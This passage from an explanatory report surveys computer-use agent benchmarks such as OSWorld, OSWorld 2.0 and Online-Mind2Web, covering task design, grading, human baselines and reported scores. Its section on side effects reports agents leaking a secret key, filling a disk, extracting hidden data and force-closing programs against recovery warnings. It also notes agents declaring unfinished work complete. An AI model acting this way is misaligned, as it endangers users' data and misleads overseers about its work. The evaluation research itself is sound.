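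Other tasks need other kinds of evidence. If the task is to add certain people to an unsent email, the checker reads the recipients from the accessibility tree, because the draft is still open on the screen. If the task is to save a web page as a PDF, the checker makes its own PDF of the page and compares the two. If the correct answer changes from day to day, as a researcher's citation count does, the getter looks it up at the time of grading. The project's introductory example, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, is a request to install Spotify. Its checker runs the command `which spotify`, which prints the location of a program with that name, but doesn't start the program to see whether it works.

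According to OSWorld's documentation, a task can also list several acceptable outcomes, and the agent passes if it produces any one of them. This works only for outcomes that the designers thought of. Each checker took about two hours to write and examine. Two researchers who had not designed the task then tried it, and the team spent another 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Even so, users had reported about 300 problems by July 2025.

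### What "above human" means

Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students, who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The students completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). Their median time was 112 seconds per task, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. On a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, under the same conditions, the median time was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%.

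The students' success rate was similar for every type of software, between 70.5% and 75%. It depended much more on how long a task took. They completed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of the longer ones. Some of that decline is unsurprising, since people who are stuck take longer.

A score above 72.36% means an agent completed more of these mostly short tasks than students who were new to the software. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day, or a designer who knows GIMP, would probably have done much better. The score is also weak evidence of how well an agent would handle jobs that take an afternoon.

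Another weakness of the human baseline is that it comes from the original tasks and checkers. Some students may have failed because of ambiguous instructions or faulty checkers that the maintainers have since repaired. XLANG Lab kept the old figure of about 72% as its estimate for the repaired version. Students would probably score higher on that version, so an agent that scores just above 72% may not be better than they are.

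### The first agents

The best agent in the original study, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks. It worked only from the accessibility tree, which lists the name and exact position of each button, without a screenshot. With only a screenshot, no model scored above 5.8%. In another test, numbered boxes marked the buttons and fields on the screen, so that a model could choose a number instead of working out coordinates. The best score with this method was 11.77%.

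The main problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in more than 75% of the 550 failed runs that Xie and colleagues examined. The agent often described a correct plan in its code comments but clicked beside the button. It then clicked again in the same wrong place, or opened a window that it could not close.

Agents also lacked basic knowledge of the software. One that had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP couldn't find the right menu and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Claude 3 Opus, which matched GPT-4's vision model on common benchmarks of the time, treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it, when it would open it. Agents also failed more often after small changes to the screen. On 28 tasks that one agent had been fairly good at, moving or shrinking the window, or covering the screen with an unrelated program, reduced its success rate by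 60 to 80%.

The agents were relatively good at tasks that needed few clicks. They could monitor the processor for 30 seconds and report the results, which people found hard, but they struggled to remove the highlighting from a document, which people found easy. The agents did worst on tasks that involved several applications, and none completed as many as 8% of them. The students did about as well on these as on the rest.

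### The same design on Windows and Android

Two other benchmarks use the same approach on systems that more people own. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has 154 tasks, about two thirds of them adapted from OSWorld and the rest written for Windows programs such as File Explorer and Paint. Its best agent scored 19.5%, compared with 74.5% for a person without help. Human scores varied more than in the OSWorld study, from 92% on simple Windows utilities to 43% on the media player VLC.

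Bonatti and colleagues' main improvement was to make testing faster. An operating system can't run faster than real time the way a physics simulation can, so running a few hundred tasks one after another can take a day or more. They rented a separate cloud computer for each group of tasks, which reduced a full test to as little as 20 minutes. OSWorld's maintainers later adopted the idea and now run up to 50 virtual machines at once.

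AndroidWorld does the same for phones. Its 116 task templates can each produce many variants, and its checkers inspect the device's state.

### From 12% to 90%

Reported scores come from either the original test, released in April 2024, or OSWorld-Verified, which replaced it in July 2025 after the maintainers repaired faulty tasks and checkers. The new version has the same 369 tasks, but its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, and Xie and colleagues ask developers to compare their results only with others on the new version. Developers may also leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, because they are difficult to set up. Leaving them out can change a score slightly. For example, an agent that completes 300 tasks but none of those eight scores 81.3% on the full set and 83.1% on the remaining 361.

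The maintainers run each agent on the official list themselves or, for institutions they trust, examine the records of its runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of that list from August 2026, contains most of the scores in this table.

| Date | Agent | Version | Step budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | Original | 15 | 12.2% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Verified | 150 | 60.8% |
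| December 2025 | Agent S3, selecting from ten attempts | Verified | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | Verified | 100 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | Verified | 100 | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | 86.0% |

The step budget also grew, which makes the rise in scores look somewhat steeper than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But most of the progress did not come from the extra steps. In November 2025, an agent from GBOX.AI scored 64.2% with the original budget of 15 steps, about five times the best score in the original study.

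Better clicking explains part of the improvement. In the July 2025 results, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 23.0% on its own with 100 steps, and 51.0% when combined with Jedi, a small model trained to find the right place on the screen. The two scaffolds differed in other ways, but the result fits the earlier finding that agents planned better than they clicked. XLANG Lab also credits large collections of recordings of people using computers, which developers used to train the most successful specialised models. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% without the accessibility tree that GPT-4 had relied on. The best score in that category in the original study was 5.8%.

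In December 2025, Agent S3 became the first agent on the official list to pass the human baseline, but it made ten attempts at each task and selected one. A similar version averaged 66.0% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts are harmless in a virtual machine that returns to its snapshot each time, but on somebody's own computer the nine rejected attempts might already have sent emails or deleted files. In February 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent reached 74.5% with one attempt per task, which is a fairer comparison with the students who set the human baseline.

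Not every published score is on the official list. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page on the benchmark-results site gentic.news, gives that model 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, but Yutori's copy of the list has no entry for it. The score is plausible, since Claude Opus 5 is listed with the same score.

OSWorld-Verified is now close to saturated for the strongest agents. With 369 tasks, the sampling error on a score of 85% is about three and a half points in either direction, which is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Most entries also come from a single run. The leading agent fails only about 36 tasks, and some of those may be faulty, so the highest score possible without cheating is probably below 100%. The test can still show progress among weaker models, such as the rise of Moonshot AI's Kimi from 63.3% to 73.1% between January and April 2026. For the strongest models, the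 maintainers released OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, in June 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on it when launching GPT-6 Astra.

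## How are tasks that take a person hours built and scored?

The students who tried the original OSWorld took a median of less than two minutes per task. People would like agents to do much longer jobs, so *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 108 tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task, compared with about 30 for agents on the original benchmark.

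Long tasks are harder to write and score than short ones. A job with dozens of requirements usually has many correct solutions, and most attempts complete only part of it.

### Writing an afternoon's work

Companies rarely publish their real workflows, which often contain private data and depend on in-house software, so Yuan and colleagues tried several other ways to find tasks. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but took a long time. Questionnaires were quick, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A language model proposed many tasks, but they often had unrealistic files or strung together unrelated operations. In the end, about 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, then wrote the instruction, the files and the checker.

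This is a weakness in a test of professional work, because someone who has just learned video editing from YouTube may not know what an editor would care about. The annotators did use real material where they could, such as an Airbnb receipt and an airline ticket.

The designers wanted tasks whose steps depend on one another, so they rejected those that were long only because they repeated an operation or joined separate errands. About 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or services. The others require detailed work in one program. In one of these, the agent must rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD.

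Many of the tasks need an email account, a bank or a company's internal systems, so the team built and hosts 31 websites. MailHub stands in for Gmail, VaultBank for an online bank and TeamChat for Slack. The invented names keep an agent that has closed a tab from ending up at the real Gmail. Each site keeps its contents in a structured file. The annotator edits this file before the run to fill the inbox or bank account, and the checker reads it afterwards to identify what the agent changed. The agent can still search the open web.

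Ten of the tasks change while the agent is working. In one, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form according to rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. Partway through, the manager sends a message making an exception for a camera. A later message raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once, at the start, will fill in the form using outdated rules.

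Six tasks, including at least one of those ten, require information that only the user can provide. In one, a student wants help applying for a visa document, but the programme costs $18,000 and the financial certificate on the computer shows only $12,000. The agent should ask the user about this before it submits anything. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from a limited set of facts about the task. Human reviewers examined its answers at various points in 20 tasks and judged every answer reasonable.

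### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task asks the agent to claim expenses for a trip. The user attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford University. According to the instruction, the receipts should be in the inbox, the charges should appear in the bank account, and an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. Yuan and colleagues describe one agent's run in detail.

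The run began with the reimbursement policy open in a word processor and browser tabs for the inbox, the bank and ExpenseFlow (the claims system). By step 9, the agent had scrolled to the policy's codes for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then turned to the inbox, which held flight tickets, a conference registration and receipts for two Airbnb stays. The agent had to pick out the total, $2,353.99, from the receipt for four nights near Stanford, which also listed $1,846.00 for the room, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38.

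At step 139, the agent opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else. About a hundred steps later, it filtered the bank's transactions and compared the flights and stays with the receipts. It wrote a short Python program that assembled three Word documents with screenshots of the evidence. By step 290, it was filling in the form, and at step 492 it submitted a claim with five expense lines, the three documents and an approver.

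The claim scored 0.76, though a finance office might well have sent it back. It had small errors in the location for a daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments.

A new email may also arrive during the run that affects what the user should claim. If the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the agent is supposed to ask the user before submitting.

### Scoring by checkpoints

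OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average. Suppose the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and xⱼ is 1 if the final state meets checkpoint j and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the task is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An agent's partial score is the average of s over all tasks, and its binary completion is the share of tasks with s = 1. The expense claim therefore counts as 0.76 of a task in the partial score and as a failure in binary completion. The order in which the agent meets the checkpoints does not affect either measure.

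Most checkpoints inspect a file or a website's data. When a requirement needs more judgement, such as whether an edited picture looks right, a model judge answers specific yes-or-no questions. These questions account for 11.5% of the total score, and for at most half the score of any single task. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on states from 20 tasks, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints.

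They also tested each task. A coding agent wrote tests for its checker, two people who had not written the task completed it from start to finish, and several strong agents attempted it. The reviewers looked for ways to earn points without completing the task. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route but the checker verified only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route. The reviewers also looked for false negatives, such as a correct answer that lost points for harmless formatting, and removed tasks that remained ambiguous or impossible.

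### Why partial scores run far ahead of completion

If a task has n independent requirements and an agent meets each with probability q, it meets all of them with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, this is 95% for one requirement, 60% for ten and 25% for 27. The expected partial score is 95% in all three cases, so an agent with a high partial score can still fail to complete most long tasks.

Real results don't follow this formula closely. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If each task had 27 independent and equally difficult checkpoints, q = 0.548 would produce about one complete task in eleven million. Completing 20.6% would require q to be about 0.94.

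Checkpoint results are not independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that meets every checkpoint on half of the tasks and 10% of the checkpoints on the other half has a partial score of 55% and completes 50% of the tasks. Results within a task also have common causes. An agent that misreads the expense policy may enter the wrong code on several lines, while one that understands it will probably get them all right. If the checkpoints in each task either all pass or all fail, the partial score equals the completion rate.

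The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the checker. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 0.5% chance of rejecting correct work, about 13% of perfect runs would fail on binary completion, though their partial scores would hardly change.

Binary completion is the better guide for someone who wants to delegate a whole job without checking the result. The partial score is more useful for following progress, but it depends on how the designers divided and weighted each task, and a task with many easy checkpoints gives a lot of credit for an unusable result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes between them better.

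### The launch results

These are the main results from June 2026, with a budget of 500 steps and each model at its highest reasoning setting, except Qwen 3.7-Plus, which ran with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
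| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

"Batched" means that the model could make several tool calls in one step. Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% without batching.

Completion rates and partial scores rank some models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. Changing a model's reasoning effort can also raise one measure while lowering the other. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from the benchmark's data partner, lists Sonnet 4.6 at 9.3% completion and a 33.9% partial score with medium effort. With maximum effort, its partial score was almost eight points higher, but it completed one fewer task.

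The published averages imply that, on the tasks each model did not finish, Opus 4.8 scored about 43% and GPT-5.5 about 42%. Most of the difference between them therefore comes from tasks that Opus 4.8 finished.

A full run with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, or about $350 for each finished task, compared with about $200 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, paying a person for two hours' work would often be cheaper.

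Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. Yuan and colleagues analysed four models' results by task length, though not those of Opus 4.8. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Both completed about 5% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take up to six hours.

Seventeen tasks is a small sample. An agent that could complete 10% of such tasks would fail all 17 about one time in six. The times are also approximate, because two annotators estimated each one as a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. Still, all four models declined in much the same way, so the trend is probably real.

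Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged a partial score above 70%. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button was in the last screenshot.

### What went wrong

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at handling hidden state, their term for information that the task depends on but the instruction does not provide. Examples include an employee number in an old claim, the status of each row in a long list, and a rule that has changed since the agent read it.

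The raw scores do not show this clearly. On tasks that required agents to infer unstated information, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4%, slightly above its overall average. It did worse on tasks that involved editing media or following a tutorial. The conclusion relies on the researchers' reading of the trajectories, in which they judged whether each agent had reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. This is better evidence of a cause than an average score, since an agent may fail before it reaches the difficult part, but it depends more on judgement.

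Agents also lost track of requirements they had already read, including file formats and naming rules. On the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible spreadsheet and preserved that row, but it missed a late approval in the chat. These methods were typical of the two models, since GPT-5.5 tends to write code that bypasses the interface and Opus 4.7 relies more on windows and menus.

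Few runs included much checking. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of activity for every model studied. In 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, and 86 of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared the task finished with important work undone or insufficiently checked. Steps or time seriously limited 26 of Opus 4.7's runs but only one of GPT-5.5's, so a larger step budget would have helped GPT-5.5 little.

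These counts come from labels that GPT-5.5 itself assigned and people then verified, and each model ran each task only once. For each of these two models, more than 40 failed runs plausibly involved a mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or checker recorded. On the visa task, for example, Opus 4.7 noticed the missing money, asked the user, checked the new certificate and submitted the application, but lost points because the checker standardised the answers incorrectly. Errors in the benchmark therefore probably account for some of the gap between the models' scores and 100%, despite the quality checks.

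### Damage that the score leaves out

For some tasks, OSWorld 2.0 also runs up to eight checks for harmful side effects. They cover exposed passwords and keys, damaged documents, full disks, leftover programs and weakened security settings. The results go into a separate report and do not affect the score.

One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, and published a secret access key along with it. Another detected that the computer had only 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. The original OSWorld had no efficient way to detect this kind of harm. The new checks are an improvement, but they find only the kinds of damage that their designers anticipated.

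The researchers also read all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to look for risky shortcuts. In about 14% of the runs, the agent extracted hidden data from the browser or an application. In a third of all runs (45 by Opus 4.7 and 27 by GPT-5.5), the agent bypassed the visible interface, for instance by changing system settings or forcing a program to close.

Some shortcuts are harmless, and the original OSWorld deliberately let agents use the terminal. But one agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which could destroy someone's unsaved work on a real computer.

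### Which of the newer scores can be compared?

The official leaderboard has not kept up with new models. In early September it had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Newer scores come mostly from AI companies and the benchmark's partners, who have used different versions of the test. An update in August changed both tasks and grading. Steel.dev records the test conditions for most of the figures in this table.

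| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August version with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Listed by Snorkel AI, maximum effort, version unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks from the August version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – | Anthropic, average of five runs |
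| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, offline tasks from the August version, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August version |

The 70.6% for Opus 5 is a partial score, so it should be compared with 77.7%, not 44.3%, which still leaves a gap of seven points. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at each of five effort levels, and the two completion rates differ at every level. This suggests two sets of runs, perhaps on different versions of the benchmark. The 44.33% also doesn't match a whole number of the 108 tasks (47 would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%), so it must be an average over several runs or leave some tasks out.

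Three other results for Opus 5 are close together: 70.6% from Anthropic, 68.3% from Snorkel AI, and 70.2% on the offline tasks in OpenAI's comparison. A partial score of about 70% and a completion rate of about 31% are therefore the safer figures. This is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6%.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is also a partial-credit score, so it is not comparable to the 86% that Claude Fable 5 reached on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI estimates that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes Astra faster than a skilled person on the median task, but it misses more than a quarter of the credit on average.

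Costs have also fallen. Simular, which helped develop the benchmark, reported that its own agent completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. In late November, Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Projects from professionals

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The benchmark covers 55 fields, including law, manufacturing and agriculture, and had 1,490 tasks at launch, 323 of which still awaited quality control. The researchers published only 150 tasks and plan to move private ones into the public set over time, so that developers cannot tune their agents to a fixed list. Most tasks have a gate, a basic requirement that the agent must meet before it can earn any points for quality. If an agent writes instructions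 for a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something, it scores zero, however accurate the rest of the work is. A checkpoint system might deduct only a few points for the same mistake.

At launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best overall result, earning full credit on 24% of the public tasks. It passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other agent passed more than one. In December, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1, although some of the increase may come from changes to the test. Only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, and agents often wrote scripts for those too. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether an agent can produce professional work than of whether it can use a graphical interface.

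### Long sessions on the live web

Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) based *Odysseys* on what people actually do online. They recruited 248 people to label their own browsing histories, kept 696 of the resulting sessions, and had a language model combine related ones into longer tasks. Together with tasks written by the researchers or a model, these made a set of 200 tasks on the live web. One easy task asks for a recipe for Brussels sprouts, a green cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher part. OSWorld 2.0's designers would probably have rejected it, because a mistake with the recipe doesn't affect the other two parts. Each task has about six requirements, and a model judge checks them one at a time against the screenshots and actions from the whole run. On 120 runs that people also graded, this method agreed with the human grades much better than a judge that gave a single verdict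 (Cohen's kappa of 0.85 versus 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average and completed 44.5% of the tasks. If each task had six requirements and the model met each one independently at that rate, it would complete only about 11% of tasks, so failures cluster in the same tasks here too. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but 11% of the hard ones, which involve more steps and more websites. Opus 4.6 often kept researching until it ran out of steps, without writing the document the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a detailed and sensible plan, then stopped after a few steps. Both scored zero on a task involving a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums and on similarly broad tasks, usually because they were still collecting details such as schedules when the run ended.

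## Can a test on a changing web be repeated?

Odysseys runs on the live web, so an agent tested in March may find different pages from one tested in September. Most OSWorld tasks avoid this problem because the tester can return the virtual machine to its snapshot before every run. But some tasks send the agent to real websites, and restoring the snapshot doesn't undo changes to those sites, such as a new version of an airline's search form.

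A test is repeatable if the same agent gets about the same score each time it takes the test. Small differences are normal because language models choose their words partly at random. On the live web, the score may also change because the websites have changed, and readers can't identify the cause from the score alone.

### What changes between two runs

Suppose an agent must find the cheapest hotel in Chicago with a pool for the first weekend in May. On Monday the answer is a hotel at $142. By Thursday that hotel has raised its price, and a checker that still uses Monday's answer will fail an agent that completed the task correctly. By June the task is impossible because the weekend has passed. A site redesign can also make the task harder without changing the answer, for instance by moving the pool filter into a new menu.

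Websites also treat visitors differently. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small tests of Anthropic's coding tool. CNN's server refused a request that identified itself as Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. The tool got a blank result from Booking.com, whose firewall answered a direct request with a bot check. The tool did not contact Reddit or the BBC, because it first checks each site against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains. These were informal tests of one company's product, but they show that two agents can face different versions of the same task on the same day. If a site blocks one company's agent and admits another's, the benchmark score partly measures the site's policy.

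Test results can depend on location because some sites restrict visitors by country, and many others adjust prices, currency or language. They can also depend on the search engine, and the Jingdong team's GAIA score fell sharply after a switch from Google to Bing. Even a single search engine changes its rankings over time.

The agent itself may also have changed. Mialon and colleagues noted that companies can alter a model behind an API, so somebody who repeats a test a year later may be testing a different model on a different web. They considered GAIA robust to randomness in a model's wording because it grades only the final answer, but a random choice early in a run can still lead the agent to another page and another answer. Where they could, they ran each model three times and averaged the results.

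### Three hundred faults in OSWorld

OSWorld is the best-documented case of a benchmark going wrong in this way. In the 15 months after its release, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and others reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab, about ten people spent two months checking and repairing them. If they worked full time, they spent around 3,200 hours, compared with the 1,800 hours the original team spent creating the tasks.

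Many of the problems came from changes to websites. Speedtest.net had removed the option to export results as a CSV file, which one task depended on. Budget.com, a car-rental site, had introduced CAPTCHAs. Apple had changed the format of the web addresses for its product comparisons, so a checker that expected the old format no longer recognised the right page. Other problems had nothing to do with websites.

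| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Checkers relied on the HTML structure of pages that had since changed | Check the page's address instead, and in some cases accept a close match |
| SeatGeek, a ticket site, blocked automated visitors | Use Ticketek, a similar site |
| Booking tasks ran out of available dates | Extend the booking period from four months to eight or more |
| LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time on a rented machine | Halve the size of the virtual machine's image and adjust the disk speed |
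| Google Drive blocked all downloads of task files when demand was high | Move the files to Hugging Face |
| Missing fonts changed the formatting of documents and slides | Install all the fonts |

Timing caused some of the least visible faults. In one task, the user wants a screenshot pasted into a document "where my cursor is located". To put the cursor on the ninth line, the setup script presses the down arrow eight times. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading, the key presses have no effect, and the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place. The task could therefore work on a fast computer and be broken on a slow one. XLANG Lab mentions "seemingly absurd situations where machine performance correlates with evaluation results". The maintainers made the script wait until the document had opened and adjusted the delays between actions for different types of rented machine.

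Most of these repairs have drawbacks. A task on Ticketek differs slightly from the same task on SeatGeek, and a checker that accepts similar web addresses may accept a wrong page. For some heavily protected sites, the maintainers added a proxy, a relay that makes the agent's traffic appear to come from another address. This makes the test more stable, but a user's own agent may not have a proxy. To keep scores as comparable as possible, the maintainers mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only when they had to. They also marked the tasks that were likely to break again.

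### Private repairs

Before July 2025, a laboratory that found a broken task in OSWorld could fix its own copy, and XLANG Lab reports that most people had no motivation to tell the maintainers. Different groups gradually ended up with different versions of the benchmark, and some modified tasks to get higher scores.

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and an agent completes 80% of the others. Its score on the public version is 72%. If its developer has repaired the broken tasks without reporting it, and they are no harder than the rest, the same agent scores 80%. Anyone comparing the two scores would mistake the eight-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

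The maintainers responded by offering a shared platform on Amazon's cloud service and running agents there themselves, so every agent on the verified list is tested on the same tasks and similar machines. Developers have to submit their agents' code and allow it to be published, which some companies will not want to do, and the maintainers have to keep finding time for the work. They also recommended automatic monitoring to catch broken tasks early, and simulated pages for tasks that depend on outside sites. OSWorld 2.0 largely followed the second recommendation by hosting its own websites.

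### Copies of websites

WebArena, released in 2023, tests agents on copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. The price of a kettle in the shop stays the same until somebody changes the database. An agent can buy the kettle, review it or cancel the order without affecting a real seller. The tester can restore the original data afterwards, which is essential because otherwise one agent's forum post would still be there when the next agent starts.

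VisualWebArena uses the same method for tasks that depend on images, such as finding an item in classified ads by its appearance. WorkArena instead uses ServiceNow, a commercial product that companies use for jobs like ordering equipment and reporting computer faults. The agent works in a separate instance filled with test data. The interface is as complicated as the one office workers use, but the test depends on a company that can update its software or withdraw access.

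The main weakness of copied sites is their lack of variety. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, point out that a full replica of a modern website is very difficult to build, so a benchmark can offer only a few. Developers who repeatedly test on the same copied shop may also unintentionally tune their agent to it. Copies usually lack some nuisances of the live web, such as advertising pop-ups and bot checks. A high score on WebArena is therefore good evidence that an agent can operate its copied sites, but weaker evidence that it can operate other sites.

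### Fixed documents and a simulated phone

For research questions, freezing the documents may be enough. BrowseComp-Plus takes questions from BrowseComp and replaces the web with a fixed collection of pages. Some pages support the correct answers, and others look relevant but do not help. Every agent searches the same collection, and the order of the results changes only if the researcher changes the search program. This allows controlled experiments such as the study described earlier, in which researchers removed every page that supported the right answer. They could not have done this on the open web.

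A frozen collection is chosen to include the evidence for each answer, so the agent never has to discover that a useful page has moved or sits behind a login. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. Its pages become out of date, so a correct answer from today's web might not match the key. BrowseComp-Plus, which uses such a collection, therefore measures searching and reasoning well but provides little evidence of whether an agent can get information from a working website.

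Gaia2, Meta's successor to GAIA, simulates a phone with apps such as email, messages and calendars. Time passes while the agent works, and scripted events occur, such as a friend replying to a message with a different time for dinner. Researchers can replay the same events for every agent, which they could not do with real people or live websites.

But Gaia2 gets control over timing by limiting the agent to functions that the apps provide. These are the kind of defined tools that GAIA was designed to avoid, so Mialon and colleagues' objection to such tests applies here too. Gaia2 is still harder than a simple function-calling test, because the agent has to notice changes and act at the right moment.

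### Keeping live sites usable

Other designers still use the live web but try to reduce the effect of its changes. AssistantBench, like GAIA, includes only questions whose answers should not change. This makes grading easier, but Xue and colleagues object that it excludes anything that depends on current information, and any task whose result is an action on the site. A high score on AssistantBench therefore doesn't show that an agent can find today's cheapest flight, for example.

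WebVoyager covers 15 popular websites. A language model prompted with modified tasks from Mind2Web wrote its tasks, and a model grades the results. It became the most widely used test on live websites, and by early 2025 several companies had reported scores close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, so they built a simple agent that writes one Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without otherwise using the website. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

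The replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, started with 650 random tasks from the original Mind2Web. Of these, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution. Mind2Web was then about two years old, so if the decay was steady, it lost more than a quarter of its remaining usable tasks each year. The true rate may be lower, since some tasks could have been faulty from the start.

The final set has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of the tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten versions of Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from a smaller live version called Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new. The researchers sorted them by the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones take six to ten, and the 74 hard ones take at least eleven. The simple search agent completed 22% of a sample, with success rates of about half on the easy tasks and 3%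 on the hard ones.

Xue and colleagues promised to replace any task that stops working with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but its contents will slowly change, and scores from different years will be comparable only if the replacements are equally difficult. The researchers also left out sites with strong protection against bots, which was probably unavoidable but means that the benchmark represents only the part of the web that agents can readily access.

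### Progress that shrank under inspection

Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on the 300 tasks. Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people examined the record of every run and decided whether the agent had completed the task, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Agent | Success rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
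| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Operator and Browser Use were among the agents with published scores of almost 90% on WebVoyager. Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The researchers write that the three did worse, but the differences are at most eight tasks out of 300, which could easily be chance.

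The contrast with WebVoyager doesn't show how much lenient grading inflated the older scores, because three things had changed at once: the tasks were different, people had replaced the model judge, and the agents could no longer use Google to avoid navigating the site. The simple search agent's success rate also fell by more than half, which suggests that the tasks themselves account for much of the difference. An agent can score 90% on one set of live tasks and 61% on a harder set without any error in either score.

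The results by difficulty support this. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%, close to what their reputations suggested. On average, the six agents' success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes.

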